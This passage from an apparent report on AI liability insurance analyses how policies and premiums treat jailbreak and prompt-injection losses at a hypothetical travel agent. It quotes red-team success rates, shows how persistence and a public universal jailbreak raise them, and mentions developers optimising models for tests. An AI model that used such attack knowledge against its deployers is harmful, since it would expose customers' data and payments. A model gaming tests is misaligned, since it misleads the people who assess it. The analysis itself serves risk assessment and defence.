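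The trigger works even less well for a rare and expensive loss. The company put the chance of a serious passport leak at 4% a year, or about one every 25 years. A leak in the third year wouldn't show that this estimate was wrong. Ordinary insurance would pay anyway, just as a fire insurer that expects one house in 1,000 to burn down each year still pays the owner of the house that does. An underperformance trigger covers the risk that the insurer and the policyholder have misjudged the model, so it excludes damage from a jailbreak that works as often as they expected, however severe the damage is.

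The company could argue that any leak is a failure "to perform as intended" because it never intended its agent to reveal passports. This argument fits Armilla's launch announcement better than it fits the Financial Times account, and only the policy's definition could settle whether it holds.

The company could also point to a newly discovered jailbreak that works nearly every time. The model hasn't changed, and the insurer might say that it responds to any given message as it did during the assessment. The company could reply that the messages have changed. Armilla's policy covers model drift, according to Insurance Journal, and drift can happen when real inputs come to differ from those used to build or test a model. The company would have a reasonable case if the policy defined drift that way.

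The choice of measure could matter more than either argument. If the policy tracks accuracy across all 1 million conversations a year, 1,000 successful jailbreaks would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the ten points in Armilla's example. The company would need a separate measure of resistance to attack.

### Armilla's broader policy

In January 2026 Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and began to describe its policy as "all risks". Armilla (2026) lists cover for claims over unintended disclosures through AI outputs, harmful or misleading outputs, and agents' incorrect decisions or improper use of tools. "Measurable underperformance" appears in the list only as one kind of model error. If the policy wording follows this list, it could cover the passport leak without proof that the agent had got worse. Armilla doesn't name jailbreaks, but its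 description of data leakage seems broad enough to include them.

Armilla calls these disclosures "non-breach" privacy incidents, which raises the question of whether a jailbreak is a breach. Vanguard AI, a package Armilla launched with Chaucer in February 2026, addresses this with two policies. Chaucer's cyber and tech E&O policy covers breaches, and Armilla's covers losses from AI behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". Chaucer gives limits of $10 million for cyber and at least $25 million for AI. Rules agreed in advance divide a mixed loss between the policies by type of harm.

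Either limit would be enough for the $1.8 million in guests' claims, so the company may not care which policy pays them. The choice would matter for the $700,000 it spent on investigation and notices. A cyber policy normally pays such costs, but Armilla's list consists mostly of other people's claims and regulators' investigations. If the rules treated the leak purely as AI behaviour, the company might have to bear the $700,000 itself.

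### Cover that depends on an audit

AIUC sells insurance to companies whose agents pass its AIUC-1 audit. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the insurance protects vendors and their customers if an agent causes harm, and that the price is meant to reflect how safe the agent is. Leung and colleagues list a limit of $50 million, twice Armilla's.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for tasks such as customer support, was the first company to go live with a policy backed by this certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including prompt injection scenarios, or about 417 tests per category on average. If 417 independent attacks of one kind all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. ElevenLabs announced the number of tests but not how many its agents failed, the policy's limit or the insurers'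 names.

AIUC tests for failures that a jailbreak can cause, including data leaks and unauthorised actions. This suggests that the insurance may cover them, but an insurer can test for a risk without covering it. A buyer would need to check whether the policy treats a deliberate attack differently from an agent's own mistake.

### Cover for lawsuits over AI output

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, designed its policy to match Verisk's standard generative AI exclusions. The policy pays legal costs and damages when third parties make claims over AI-generated output, including claims about defamation, bodily injury and data privacy. It might cover claims against the travel company by guests over the passport leak, or by strangers defrauded by fake airline notices. It would not cover the forbidden refunds, because nobody has a claim against the company for paying them.

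Testudo planned to offer up to $10 million of cover but launched in January 2026 with a limit of $8.5 million for US companies, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. The limit rose to $9.25 million when the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the product, according to Atrium's announcement.

Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote a price within an hour, based on "high-level factors" such as the customer's business, its AI application and the company that supplies its base model. Testudo also builds its pricing models from lawsuits over generative AI, which makes sense for insurance against lawsuits but may reveal little about jailbreaks. If the travel company settles quietly with its guests, the leak never enters the lawsuit data. And an insurer that quotes in an hour from such general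 information can't learn much about whether the company's own filters work. It could charge less for a more robust base model, but only if it judged developers on how well their models resist attack as well as on how often people sue over those models.

### AI wording in cyber policies

Coalition comes closest to naming a jailbreak. Its *How AI risk is covered* gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection against an AI tool to extract customer data, and says the breach response part of Coalition's cyber policy would cover it. Coalition doesn't distinguish between instructions the attacker types and instructions hidden in a document, so the passport leak appears to fit this example.

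The forbidden refund is less certain because, as with crime insurance, Coalition's examples of payment fraud involve a deceived employee, not a deceived agent.

Coalition's own pages also differ on a related loss, an accusation that a business wrongfully shared data through an AI chatbot. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) says that the network security and privacy liability part of the policy would apply. The other page says that the customer needs an extra endorsement, which typically has a sublimit. Coalition warns that neither page guarantees cover, so a customer that relied on the more generous one could have less cover than it expected.

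The insurer AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement in October 2024 for businesses that build their own models. AXA XL lists three risks: contaminated training data, the use of material without permission, and liability under the EU's AI Act. The endorsement excludes risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. The travel company, which rents its model, would have to rely on the underlying cyber policy after a jailbreak.

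The National Law Review questions whether AI wording adds anything to a cyber policy when AI is just another way to cause a data breach that the policy already covers. The wording probably adds little for a conventional hack that involves AI, but it is more useful for a jailbreak, because without it the insurer could argue that no unauthorized access took place.

| Product | Main buyer | Who bears the risk | Latest public limit | What the insurer examines | Loss from a deliberate jailbreak |
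|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | AI providers and companies using AI | Munich Re, or Mosaic with Munich Re | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) through Mosaic | Past predictions and outcomes | Not named; outside the cover unless the target measures it |
| Armilla | AI vendors and enterprises | Chaucer, Axis, Convex and other Lloyd's insurers | $25 million | An outside evaluation of the AI system | Not named; implied by cover for data leaks and agent failures |
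| AIUC | Vendors of AI agents | Insurers not named in the first announced policy | $50 million | AIUC-1 audit and tests | Tested for; cover implied |
| Testudo | US companies using generative AI | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | $9.25 million | Base model, application, business and lawsuit data | Not named; implied if a third party makes a claim |
| Coalition | Businesses buying cyber insurance | Coalition | No separate AI limit published | No separate AI test published | Data theft by prompt injection named; refunds unclear |
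| AXA XL endorsement | Businesses building their own models | AXA XL | No separate AI limit published | No separate AI test published | Not among the listed risks |

None of the six publicly excludes jailbreaks by name. The public evidence for the last column is marketing material, apart from outline descriptions of endorsements. An exclusion in the policy itself could change any of the answers.

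Trout and colleagues, who include staff of AIUC and QBE, advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of "upstream" AI providers, because one such failure could affect many policyholders. Under this exclusion, an insurer could argue that a jailbreak exploiting a weakness in the developer's model is an upstream failure. If the insurer won that argument, the travel company would lose its cover for the weaknesses it can't fix.

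### Sales, premiums and claims

Erin Kenneally said in a November interview that most companies have not bought an AI-specific policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her new company, DLTASKOP, plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, so it would gain from a larger market. But the sellers of these policies haven't published figures that would contradict her, and there is no public count of policies sold or total for premiums or claims paid.

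Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurance products they studied had a published record of how its claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. Munich Re has a longer history but doesn't publish losses for aiSure separately. Bertram says that claims experience exists for this type of product, which first covered a fraud-detection model. That experience may help an insurer predict when a fraud detector will miss its target, but it would help little in predicting how often people will jailbreak a customer service agent.

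In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The figure doesn't show how large the losses were, how many involved an attacker or whether any insurer paid.

Insurers have also concentrated on risks other than the ones people report. A companion study to the work by Leung and colleagues examined 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type. Drift may be underreported, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. It is also easier to measure and therefore to insure, which would explain why so many products cover it.

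Companies that keep their existing tech E&O policy may have very little coverage for AI. Preet Gill of Lockton, a broker that offers Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might have a $25,000 sublimit for AI liabilities. That sublimit would cover about 1.4% of the guests' claims against the travel company.

Forecasts for the market are far larger than anything visible today. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. Cyber insurance, which has been sold for more than two decades, brought in roughly $15 billion in premiums worldwide in 2024. More than 90% of 600 businesses surveyed by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, said they would value cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But these businesses did not commit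 to buying a policy, and an extra 10% on existing premiums would fall far short of $500 billion.

New sellers are still entering the market. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. In October, Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Combining monitoring with cover suits jailbreaks, because the seller can stop an attack and will have the logs when a customer claims. But four losses the size of the travel company's $3 million leak would exceed the $10 million, so Harbor would need backing from an insurer or reinsurer to offer much cover.

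### Whether the products reward safer systems

The sellers argue that insurance gives companies a financial reason to make their AI safer. Kvist compares AIUC's approach to car insurance, where drivers get better rates for airbags and anti-lock brakes. Munich Re says a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Tom Graham of Chaucer said his company would not insure AI systems it considered too prone to breakdown. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance test results when setting prices.

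This argument is plausible, but no published data show that safer customers pay less or have fewer losses. Being selective also has limited effect while most companies go without AI insurance, because a vendor that Chaucer turns away can keep selling its product unless customers insist on cover.

Some customers do insist on AI coverage, and the sellers use this in their marketing. Armilla asks vendors on its website whether they have "a deal waiting on proof of AI coverage". Munich Re tells AI providers that a guarantee can shorten sales by removing the need for a long trial, or proof of concept (POC), and asks "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" The risk of jailbreaks is a good reason to run the trial anyway. If the guarantee covers only accuracy and the customer skips its own tests, perhaps nobody will check how well the product resists attack, and the customer will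 have no cover when an attack succeeds.

Insurance that helps to close sales can still improve safety. Suppose a vendor pays $50,000 a year for cover, and customers who require it bring in $2 million. Losing the cover could cost the vendor that $2 million, while a 10% discount for a more robust agent would save it only $5,000 a year. The vendor therefore has a strong incentive to pass the insurer's qualifying test, but little to gain from the insurer by doing better than the test requires. To reduce jailbreaks, an insurer would need to include strong attacks in the test and make the test harder as attackers improve.

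## How a premium is calculated

An insurer that wants to charge less for a robust agent has to turn test results into a price. Trout and colleagues proposed a schematic formula for this in July 2026:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | Meaning | Where the data could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a loss | Claims for similar incidents without AI, insurers' own records, red teaming |
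| Probability | Chance of a loss per unit of use | Performance tests, and eventually claims histories |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses AI | Company size or revenue, or better, counts of requests to the model |
| System factor | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | Audits and technical specifications |
| Sector factor | Adjustment for the industry | The cost of errors in that industry |
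| Accumulation loading | Extra charge because one failure could hit many policyholders | Models of shared failures |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit | The insurer's own target |

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss, the average cost of claims in a year. Insurers usually estimate how often losses happen separately from how much each one costs, because different precautions affect each. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review of insurance for electricity grids, notes that prevention mainly makes losses rarer, while quick recovery mainly makes them cheaper. It also warns that past claims are a reliable guide only if they represent the risk the insurer is now pricing. Insurers have hardly any past claims for jailbreaks.

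Revenue is a poor measure of exposure. A large company that occasionally summarises documents with AI has much less at stake than a smaller one that runs customer service agents all day. Trout and colleagues would prefer insurers to get usage data from the developers and cloud companies that supply the models, much as some car insurers collect driving data. These suppliers could also report which model version a customer runs, whether the filters are on and how often they block a request. The number of blocked requests would help an insurer estimate how many people are attacking the agent.

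Customers and insurers both have reasons to avoid sharing this much. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that customers fear an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing may face a claim itself.

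### What each kind of test measures

Trout and colleagues use performance tests to estimate probability and red teaming to estimate severity. A performance test runs the agent through a realistic sample of its work and counts the failures. If the agent made a wrongful payment in 3 of 10,000 simulated conversations, the insurer could start with a probability of 0.03%. A red team searches for the worst thing it can make the agent do. Its success rate depends on its skill and patience, so it doesn't show how often losses will occur, but the damage it achieves shows how large a loss could be. If weeks of attacks on the travel company's agent produced only a few $300 refunds, the insurer could assume a low severity. If they produced thousands of passport records, it would have to allow for a loss in the millions.

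This division works better for an agent's own mistakes than for jailbreaks. An ordinary performance test contains few attacks, so it can't show how often attacks succeed. The insurer has to take that rate from adversarial tests and estimate how many real conversations are attacks. It must also consider how closely the testers resemble the attackers. A professional red team will probably succeed more often than a traveller seeking a refund they aren't owed, and less often than a gang that specialises in one company's agent.

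Developers also report prompt injection rates unevenly. VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, including rates after repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since reported results for repeated attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but an underwriter whose customers use several models may still lack comparable rates.

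### The travel company's premium

All the inputs in this example are invented. The insurer assumes that 0.1% of the agent's 1 million conversations a year are attacks, that 2% of attacks succeed, and that 5% of successful attacks cause losses, which average $40,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000,000 × 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 × 2% | 20 |
| Losses | 20 × 5% | 1 |
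| Expected loss | 1 × $40,000 | $40,000 |
| After the three factors | $40,000 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.3 | $49,920 |
| Premium | $49,920 ÷ (1 − 0.20) | $62,400 |

The system factor of 0.8 lowers the premium because the company has good safeguards. The sector factor of 1.2 raises it because a travel business handles passports and payments. The accumulation loading of 1.3 covers the chance that the same weakness affects the insurer's other customers. The insurer keeps a 20% margin.

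If the company switched to a model with half the attack success rate, its expected loss would fall to $20,000 and its premium would halve to $31,200, saving it $31,200 a year. Without insurance, the same switch would save it an average of $20,000 in losses, so an insurer that priced this way would make robustness more valuable to its customers.

A working formula must also include expenses, such as the broker's commission, claims handling and the cost of testing the agent. Suppose testing costs the insurer $10,000 per customer, and its other expenses take 15% of the premium. The premium becomes ($49,920 + $10,000) ÷ (1 − 0.15 − 0.20), or about $92,200. Halving the attack success rate now reduces the premium to about $53,800, a fall of 42% instead of 50%, because the insurer still has to pay for the test. For a small shop with an expected loss of $500, the test would cost 20 times the expected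 loss.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates how companies adopt AI. Its insurer sets premiums using a multiplier of 2.95, which covers expected losses, losses under stress, expenses and the cost of capital. The multiplier was chosen to calibrate the simulation, so it isn't evidence of what insurers charge. But it suggests that the travel company's premium of 1.56 times its expected loss may be too low.

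The schematic formula also leaves out the retention and the limit. Suppose that 19 in 20 of the travel company's losses cost $10,000 and 1 in 20 costs $610,000. The average is still $40,000. With a $50,000 retention, the insurer pays nothing for the small losses and $560,000 for the large one, so its expected payments are $28,000 a year. To calculate this, the insurer needs to know how losses vary in size as well as their average.

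### Attackers who keep trying

In the example, halving the attack success rate halves the premium only because the insurer assumes each attack comes from a different person who tries once. A determined attacker will try again. The table shows how much the company would save, assuming that attempts are independent, that the insurer charges $62,400 at the 2% rate, and that the premium is proportional to an attacker's chance of eventually getting through.

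| Attempts per attacker | Chance of success at 2% per attempt | Chance at 1% per attempt | Premium saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | $31,200 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | $29,800 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | $16,800 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost nothing |

Real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's tests of an older Anthropic model, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

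These numbers are close to what would result if 37% of the test situations were immune to the attacks and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of working. The model would then fail 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. Three data points are too few to confirm this explanation, and other mixtures would fit too. If it is roughly right, an insurer worried about persistent attackers should care more about how many situations are vulnerable than about the success rate per attempt. Halving the 7.5% would barely change the failure rate after 100 attempts, but making half the vulnerable situations immune would halve it.

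Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open-weight model. A strict evaluator found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but found at least one for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times in the same words. Current models are much more robust, but their answers also vary, so an insurer can't treat one refusal as proof that the model will always refuse.

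Attackers also learn from their failures and from one another, which a fixed set of test prompts doesn't capture. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines a simulation that accounts for this. In the simulation, attackers start at random times during the year, and their chance of success grows with the effort they put in. On a chosen date, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on attackers make progress as quickly as if the model had no safeguards.

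The travel company's insurer could add a similar event to its calculation. Suppose a public jailbreak raises the success rate of attacks from 2% to 60% for 30 days, until the developer fixes it. The company would normally face about 82 attacks in that time, so about 48 more would succeed, adding about $95,000 in losses. If the chance of such a month is 10% a year, it adds about $9,500 to the expected annual loss and about $14,900 to the premium. The true cost would probably be higher, because news of a working jailbreak would attract more attackers.

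### Test results that don't last

An attack's measured success rate depends on how the responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models and judged the responses in different ways. For one of the attacks, a program that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model with detailed scoring instructions counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request. An insurer that put both rates into the formula would get one premium 36 times as high as the other. The travel company can avoid much of this problem by testing for events that cost it money, since its records will show whether the agent paid a refund.

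A model can block every attack in a test and still carry a significant risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (3 ÷ 129), which is above the rate in the travel company's example. Larger samples narrow this range, but only for the kinds of attacker in the sample. After 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

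Gallagher Re adds that developers increasingly optimise models for the tests used to assess them. This can raise scores without making the models more reliable in use, and can hide real differences between them (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). An insurer can reduce the problem by keeping some of its test attacks secret and replacing them often. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their tests regularly, for example every quarter, because attacks and models change from month to month.

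A policy usually lasts a year, and the model may change during that time. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of Gray Swan's attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. If a similar update halved the travel company's attack success rate six months into its policy, the expected loss for the year would be $30,000 and the right premium would be $46,800. A company that had paid $62,400 in advance would have overpaid by $15,600. If an update instead tripled the rate for the second half of the year, the expected loss would be $80,000, which is more than the insurer had collected.

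The insurer could adjust the premium whenever the model changes, but the customer would then lose some of the certainty it bought insurance for. The insurer could instead fix the premium for a year and require notice of major changes and a new test before cover continues. That would be awkward for a customer whose developer retires a model with 61 days' notice, since the customer may have no choice about the change.

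Attacks on the same model can succeed at very different rates in different products. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. An insurer that set one rate for every customer using Opus 4.6 would overcharge those who use it only for restricted coding and undercharge those who let it operate a computer this way.

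### From a successful attack to a claim

The assumption that 5% of successful attacks cause a loss has the least evidence behind it. Many jailbreaks only produce forbidden text that the user could have found elsewhere. Others cause a loss that the company never notices, or one too small to exceed its retention. The travel company's premium should be $12,480 if the true share is 1%, and $187,200 if it is 15%. Testing the model cannot narrow this range, because the share depends on what attackers want, what the agent can do and whether anyone complains.

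Public records give insurers little help in pricing jailbreak risk. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI. In its review of incidents from February to April 2026, scams using synthetic media were the largest category, and data theft through a jailbreak was one item in a smaller group. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. These businesses may have few losses, or they may settle them quietly. Trout and colleagues note that public databases rarely record what an incident cost.

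Lawsuits are easier to count, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 US generative AI lawsuits between 2020 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of them and copyright claims 11.2%. These cases may help an insurer estimate the cost of a copyright claim, but not the chance that a jailbroken AI travel agent will lead to one. To estimate severity, the insurer would do better to use the cost of ordinary data breaches, since notifying a guest about an exposed passport costs about the same whether a hacker or an AI agent exposed it.

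The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors compound. Suppose the share of conversations that are attacks, the attack success rate, the share of successes that cause a loss and the average cost could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors went in the same direction, the expected loss could be as low as $2,500 or as high as $640,000. Normally, some errors would cancel out. If they were independent and typically a factor of two, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of four, for a range of $10,000 to $160,000. A precise attack success rate therefore improves the price only a little while the other inputs remain guesses.

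### Filters, limits and discounts

Some safeguards, such as filters for suspicious messages, try to detect an attack, while others restrict what an agent can do even if an attack succeeds. A filter lowers the probability of a loss, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it. In the Opus 4.6 computer-use test, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative fall of about 27%.

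Limits on an agent's powers don't weaken in this way. If the travel company restricted its agent so that the average loss fell from $40,000 to $10,000, the premium would fall from $62,400 to $15,600, however many times an attacker tried. A rule that the agent can't pay more than $300 without a person's approval works equally well against a clever jailbreak and a clumsy one, provided the rule is built into the payment software and not just the agent's instructions.

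Trout and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, a design that keeps the instructions an agent follows separate from the data it reads. Text in a hotel's message can then supply facts but can't change the agent's plan. They say this kind of design gives deterministic guarantees, whereas a sufficiently creative attacker can get past a filter, and they want insurers to charge companies less for using the stronger protection. CaMeL works better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The company still needs to limit refunds and access to other guests' records in case a traveller is dishonest.

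Companies usually combine the two approaches. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft isolates untrusted text, runs an attack detector and tries to limit the damage from any attacks that get through. An insurer has to avoid counting these measures twice. If it measured the 2% attack success rate with the company's filters on, the rate already reflects their benefit, and lowering the company's system factor for the same filters would make the premium too low.

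Other kinds of insurance suggest how large a discount could be. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for customers with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. With a neutral system factor of 1, the travel company would pay $78,000. A 25% discount would reduce this to $58,500, and a 40% discount to $46,800. Both savings are smaller than the one from restricting the agent's powers, which suggests that an insurer should account for such limits in the severity term rather than through a standard discount.

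The discounts cyber insurers usually give for standard security controls may not be justified for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell evidence to AI underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She told Hinton that standard cyber controls would not have helped in about 92% of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Her sample includes errors and biased decisions as well as attacks, so the share could be lower for jailbreaks. Even so, multi-factor authentication only confirms who a user is, so it would not stop a properly identified traveller from jailbreaking an agent.

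### Pricing from an agent's records

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of everything an agent did during a task. They argue that an insurer should price each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment but ruinous when it has access to a company's accounts.

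The method first sorts the actions in a log into types, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting data. It then scores each action on how many things it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action happened and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. It multiplies the combined score by a measure of irreversibility, which is 0 for reading, 0.9 for a committed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The score for the whole task combines the average action score with the scores of the most dangerous actions, so one dangerous action still raises the score of a task with dozens of safe ones.

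Fixed rules turn this score into a probability of failure, then into a loss the policy would cover, given the value of the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit. The premium is the expected loss plus a small percentage, plus a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Because of that last term, the insurer charges more for a risk with rare disasters than for one with steady small losses.

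In the worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Almost all the risk comes from the ninth of its ten actions, when it changes the live records without a trial run. The method puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50, or $12,324.

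The figure for the worst cases looks too low, because with a 22.1% chance of failure, the worst 5% of outcomes would all be failures. If each failure cost the full $29,200, their average would also be $29,200, and the premium would be about $15,600. Few customers would pay either premium to insure one repair. Having a person check the database change would be much cheaper, at $80 for this kind of customer under the researchers' assumptions. Their method would stop the agent before the ninth action.

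Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. When the insurer charged every user of a product the same price, premiums differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for trace-based prices. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. In a market simulation, the overcharged customers left and the price for those who remained kept rising, a pattern called adverse selection.

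More accurate prices did not reduce losses. To reduce them, the researchers used the traces to decide when a person should review an action. In a test on 1,000 real logs from coding agents, with estimated losses, reviewing 18.8% of the tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool did so in 25.7% of tasks, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases was about $5,000.

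None of these results come from insurance claims. The simulation gives each task a hidden chance of failure and then generates a trace that reflects it, so it is unsurprising that the method can recover the risk from the trace. The risk score did much worse on 5,000 real coding logs. Given one failed task and one successful one, it rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Experts accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, so the rules seemed reasonable to them. They couldn't check the dollar amounts against real losses, and they rated the reasoning about losses as fully convincing for only 53.7% of the logs.

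The researchers limit the method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. They show mathematically that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the traces, so insuring an agent that can do anything would require an unmanageable amount of data. The travel company's agent has a narrow enough role, but an insurer could still misjudge its risk from past logs, because they would mostly record honest travellers. The first serious jailbreak might make the agent behave in ways that no earlier log contains.

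The scoring rules could also miss a data leak. Reading scores 0, so an agent could look up thousands of passport records without raising its risk score. The leak would raise the score only if the agent's reply to the attacker counted as an external message, which scores 0.8. Reviewing risky actions as they happen is more promising for jailbreaks than pricing from past traces, because a reviewer can stop an unusual refund without knowing whether an attacker or a mistake caused it.

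*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) goes further and prices each action before the agent takes it. The charge depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe alternative specified in the contract. The system sets aside a cautious reserve for each action and lets the agent proceed only if enough reserve capital is left. For the travel company, the safe alternative to paying a refund might be to pass the request to an employee. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak would then hit the reserve limit after some number of refunds, instead of continuing until someone noticed.

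### What insurers use today

These methods are proposals, and no insurer has published a rate that shows how much a lower attack success rate reduces a premium. Proeve wrote that he had not seen anyone publicly demonstrate the whole chain from a measurable signal about an AI system, to the frequency and cost of losses, to a price. He described total premiums for dedicated AI liability insurance as "immaterial". In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li also considers the pricing of agents unsettled, because agents leave thin records and can behave differently each time.

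Some insurers examine AI systems before they quote. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations and that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, added AI factors to its risk ratings in July. Neither has published how this affects its prices. Other insurers mostly ask about governance, such as who approves a new agent and whether people supervise it. Proeve is sceptical of this because cyber insurers once relied on similar questions. By his account, many applicants said they used multi-factor authentication when they had not set it up properly, and insurers began to check only after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021.

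Gallagher Re warns that insurers who can't evaluate a model independently will add a charge for uncertainty. They may also treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. If the travel company's insurer raised its estimate of the expected loss from $40,000 to $80,000 to be safe, the premium would double to $124,800. The company might then go without cover, even if its agent was safer than average.

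Insurers quote most technology companies a premium without testing the model. Vouch, Hartford, Hiscox and others sell standard tech E&O policies with an AI endorsement, and they set the premium from revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims. Vouch says its underwriters also look at how fast an AI company spends money and what its contracts require. Two companies of the same size in the same business could therefore pay the same premium even if one used a far more robust model.

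## When one jailbreak causes many claims

In the example premium, the travel company's insurer added 30% for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. The right percentage depends on how many of the insurer's other customers the same jailbreak could affect.

### Why shared losses cost more to insure

The 1,000 companies in the earlier example each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, so their insurer pays out $10 million a year on average. It also needs capital, money to draw on when claims exceed the premiums collected. EU rules require insurers to hold enough to survive all but about one year in 200.

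If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $19 million in fewer than one year in 200. The insurer has collected $10 million for the average year, so it needs another $9 million of capital. Now suppose one event strikes all 1,000 companies together, once a century on average, and they have no other losses. Each company's risk is the same as before, and the average is still $10 million a year. But the bad year costs $1 billion, and the insurer needs $990 million of capital to survive it.

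Investors want a return for putting that capital at risk. The table assumes they want 8% a year more than they could earn safely, and it leaves out the insurer's expenses. In the middle row, each company has a 0.7% chance of a loss of its own, and there is also a 1% chance of an event that hits 300 companies.

| How losses arise | Average claims | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Capital needed | Premium per company |
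|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $19 million | $9 million | $10,720 |
| Mostly independently, with a rare shared event | $10 million | $307 million | $297 million | $33,760 |
| All at once | $10 million | $1 billion | $990 million | $89,200 |

Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to insure a $1 million loss they expect once a century. Even in the mixed case, where the shared event accounts for 30% of the average loss, the premium more than triples.

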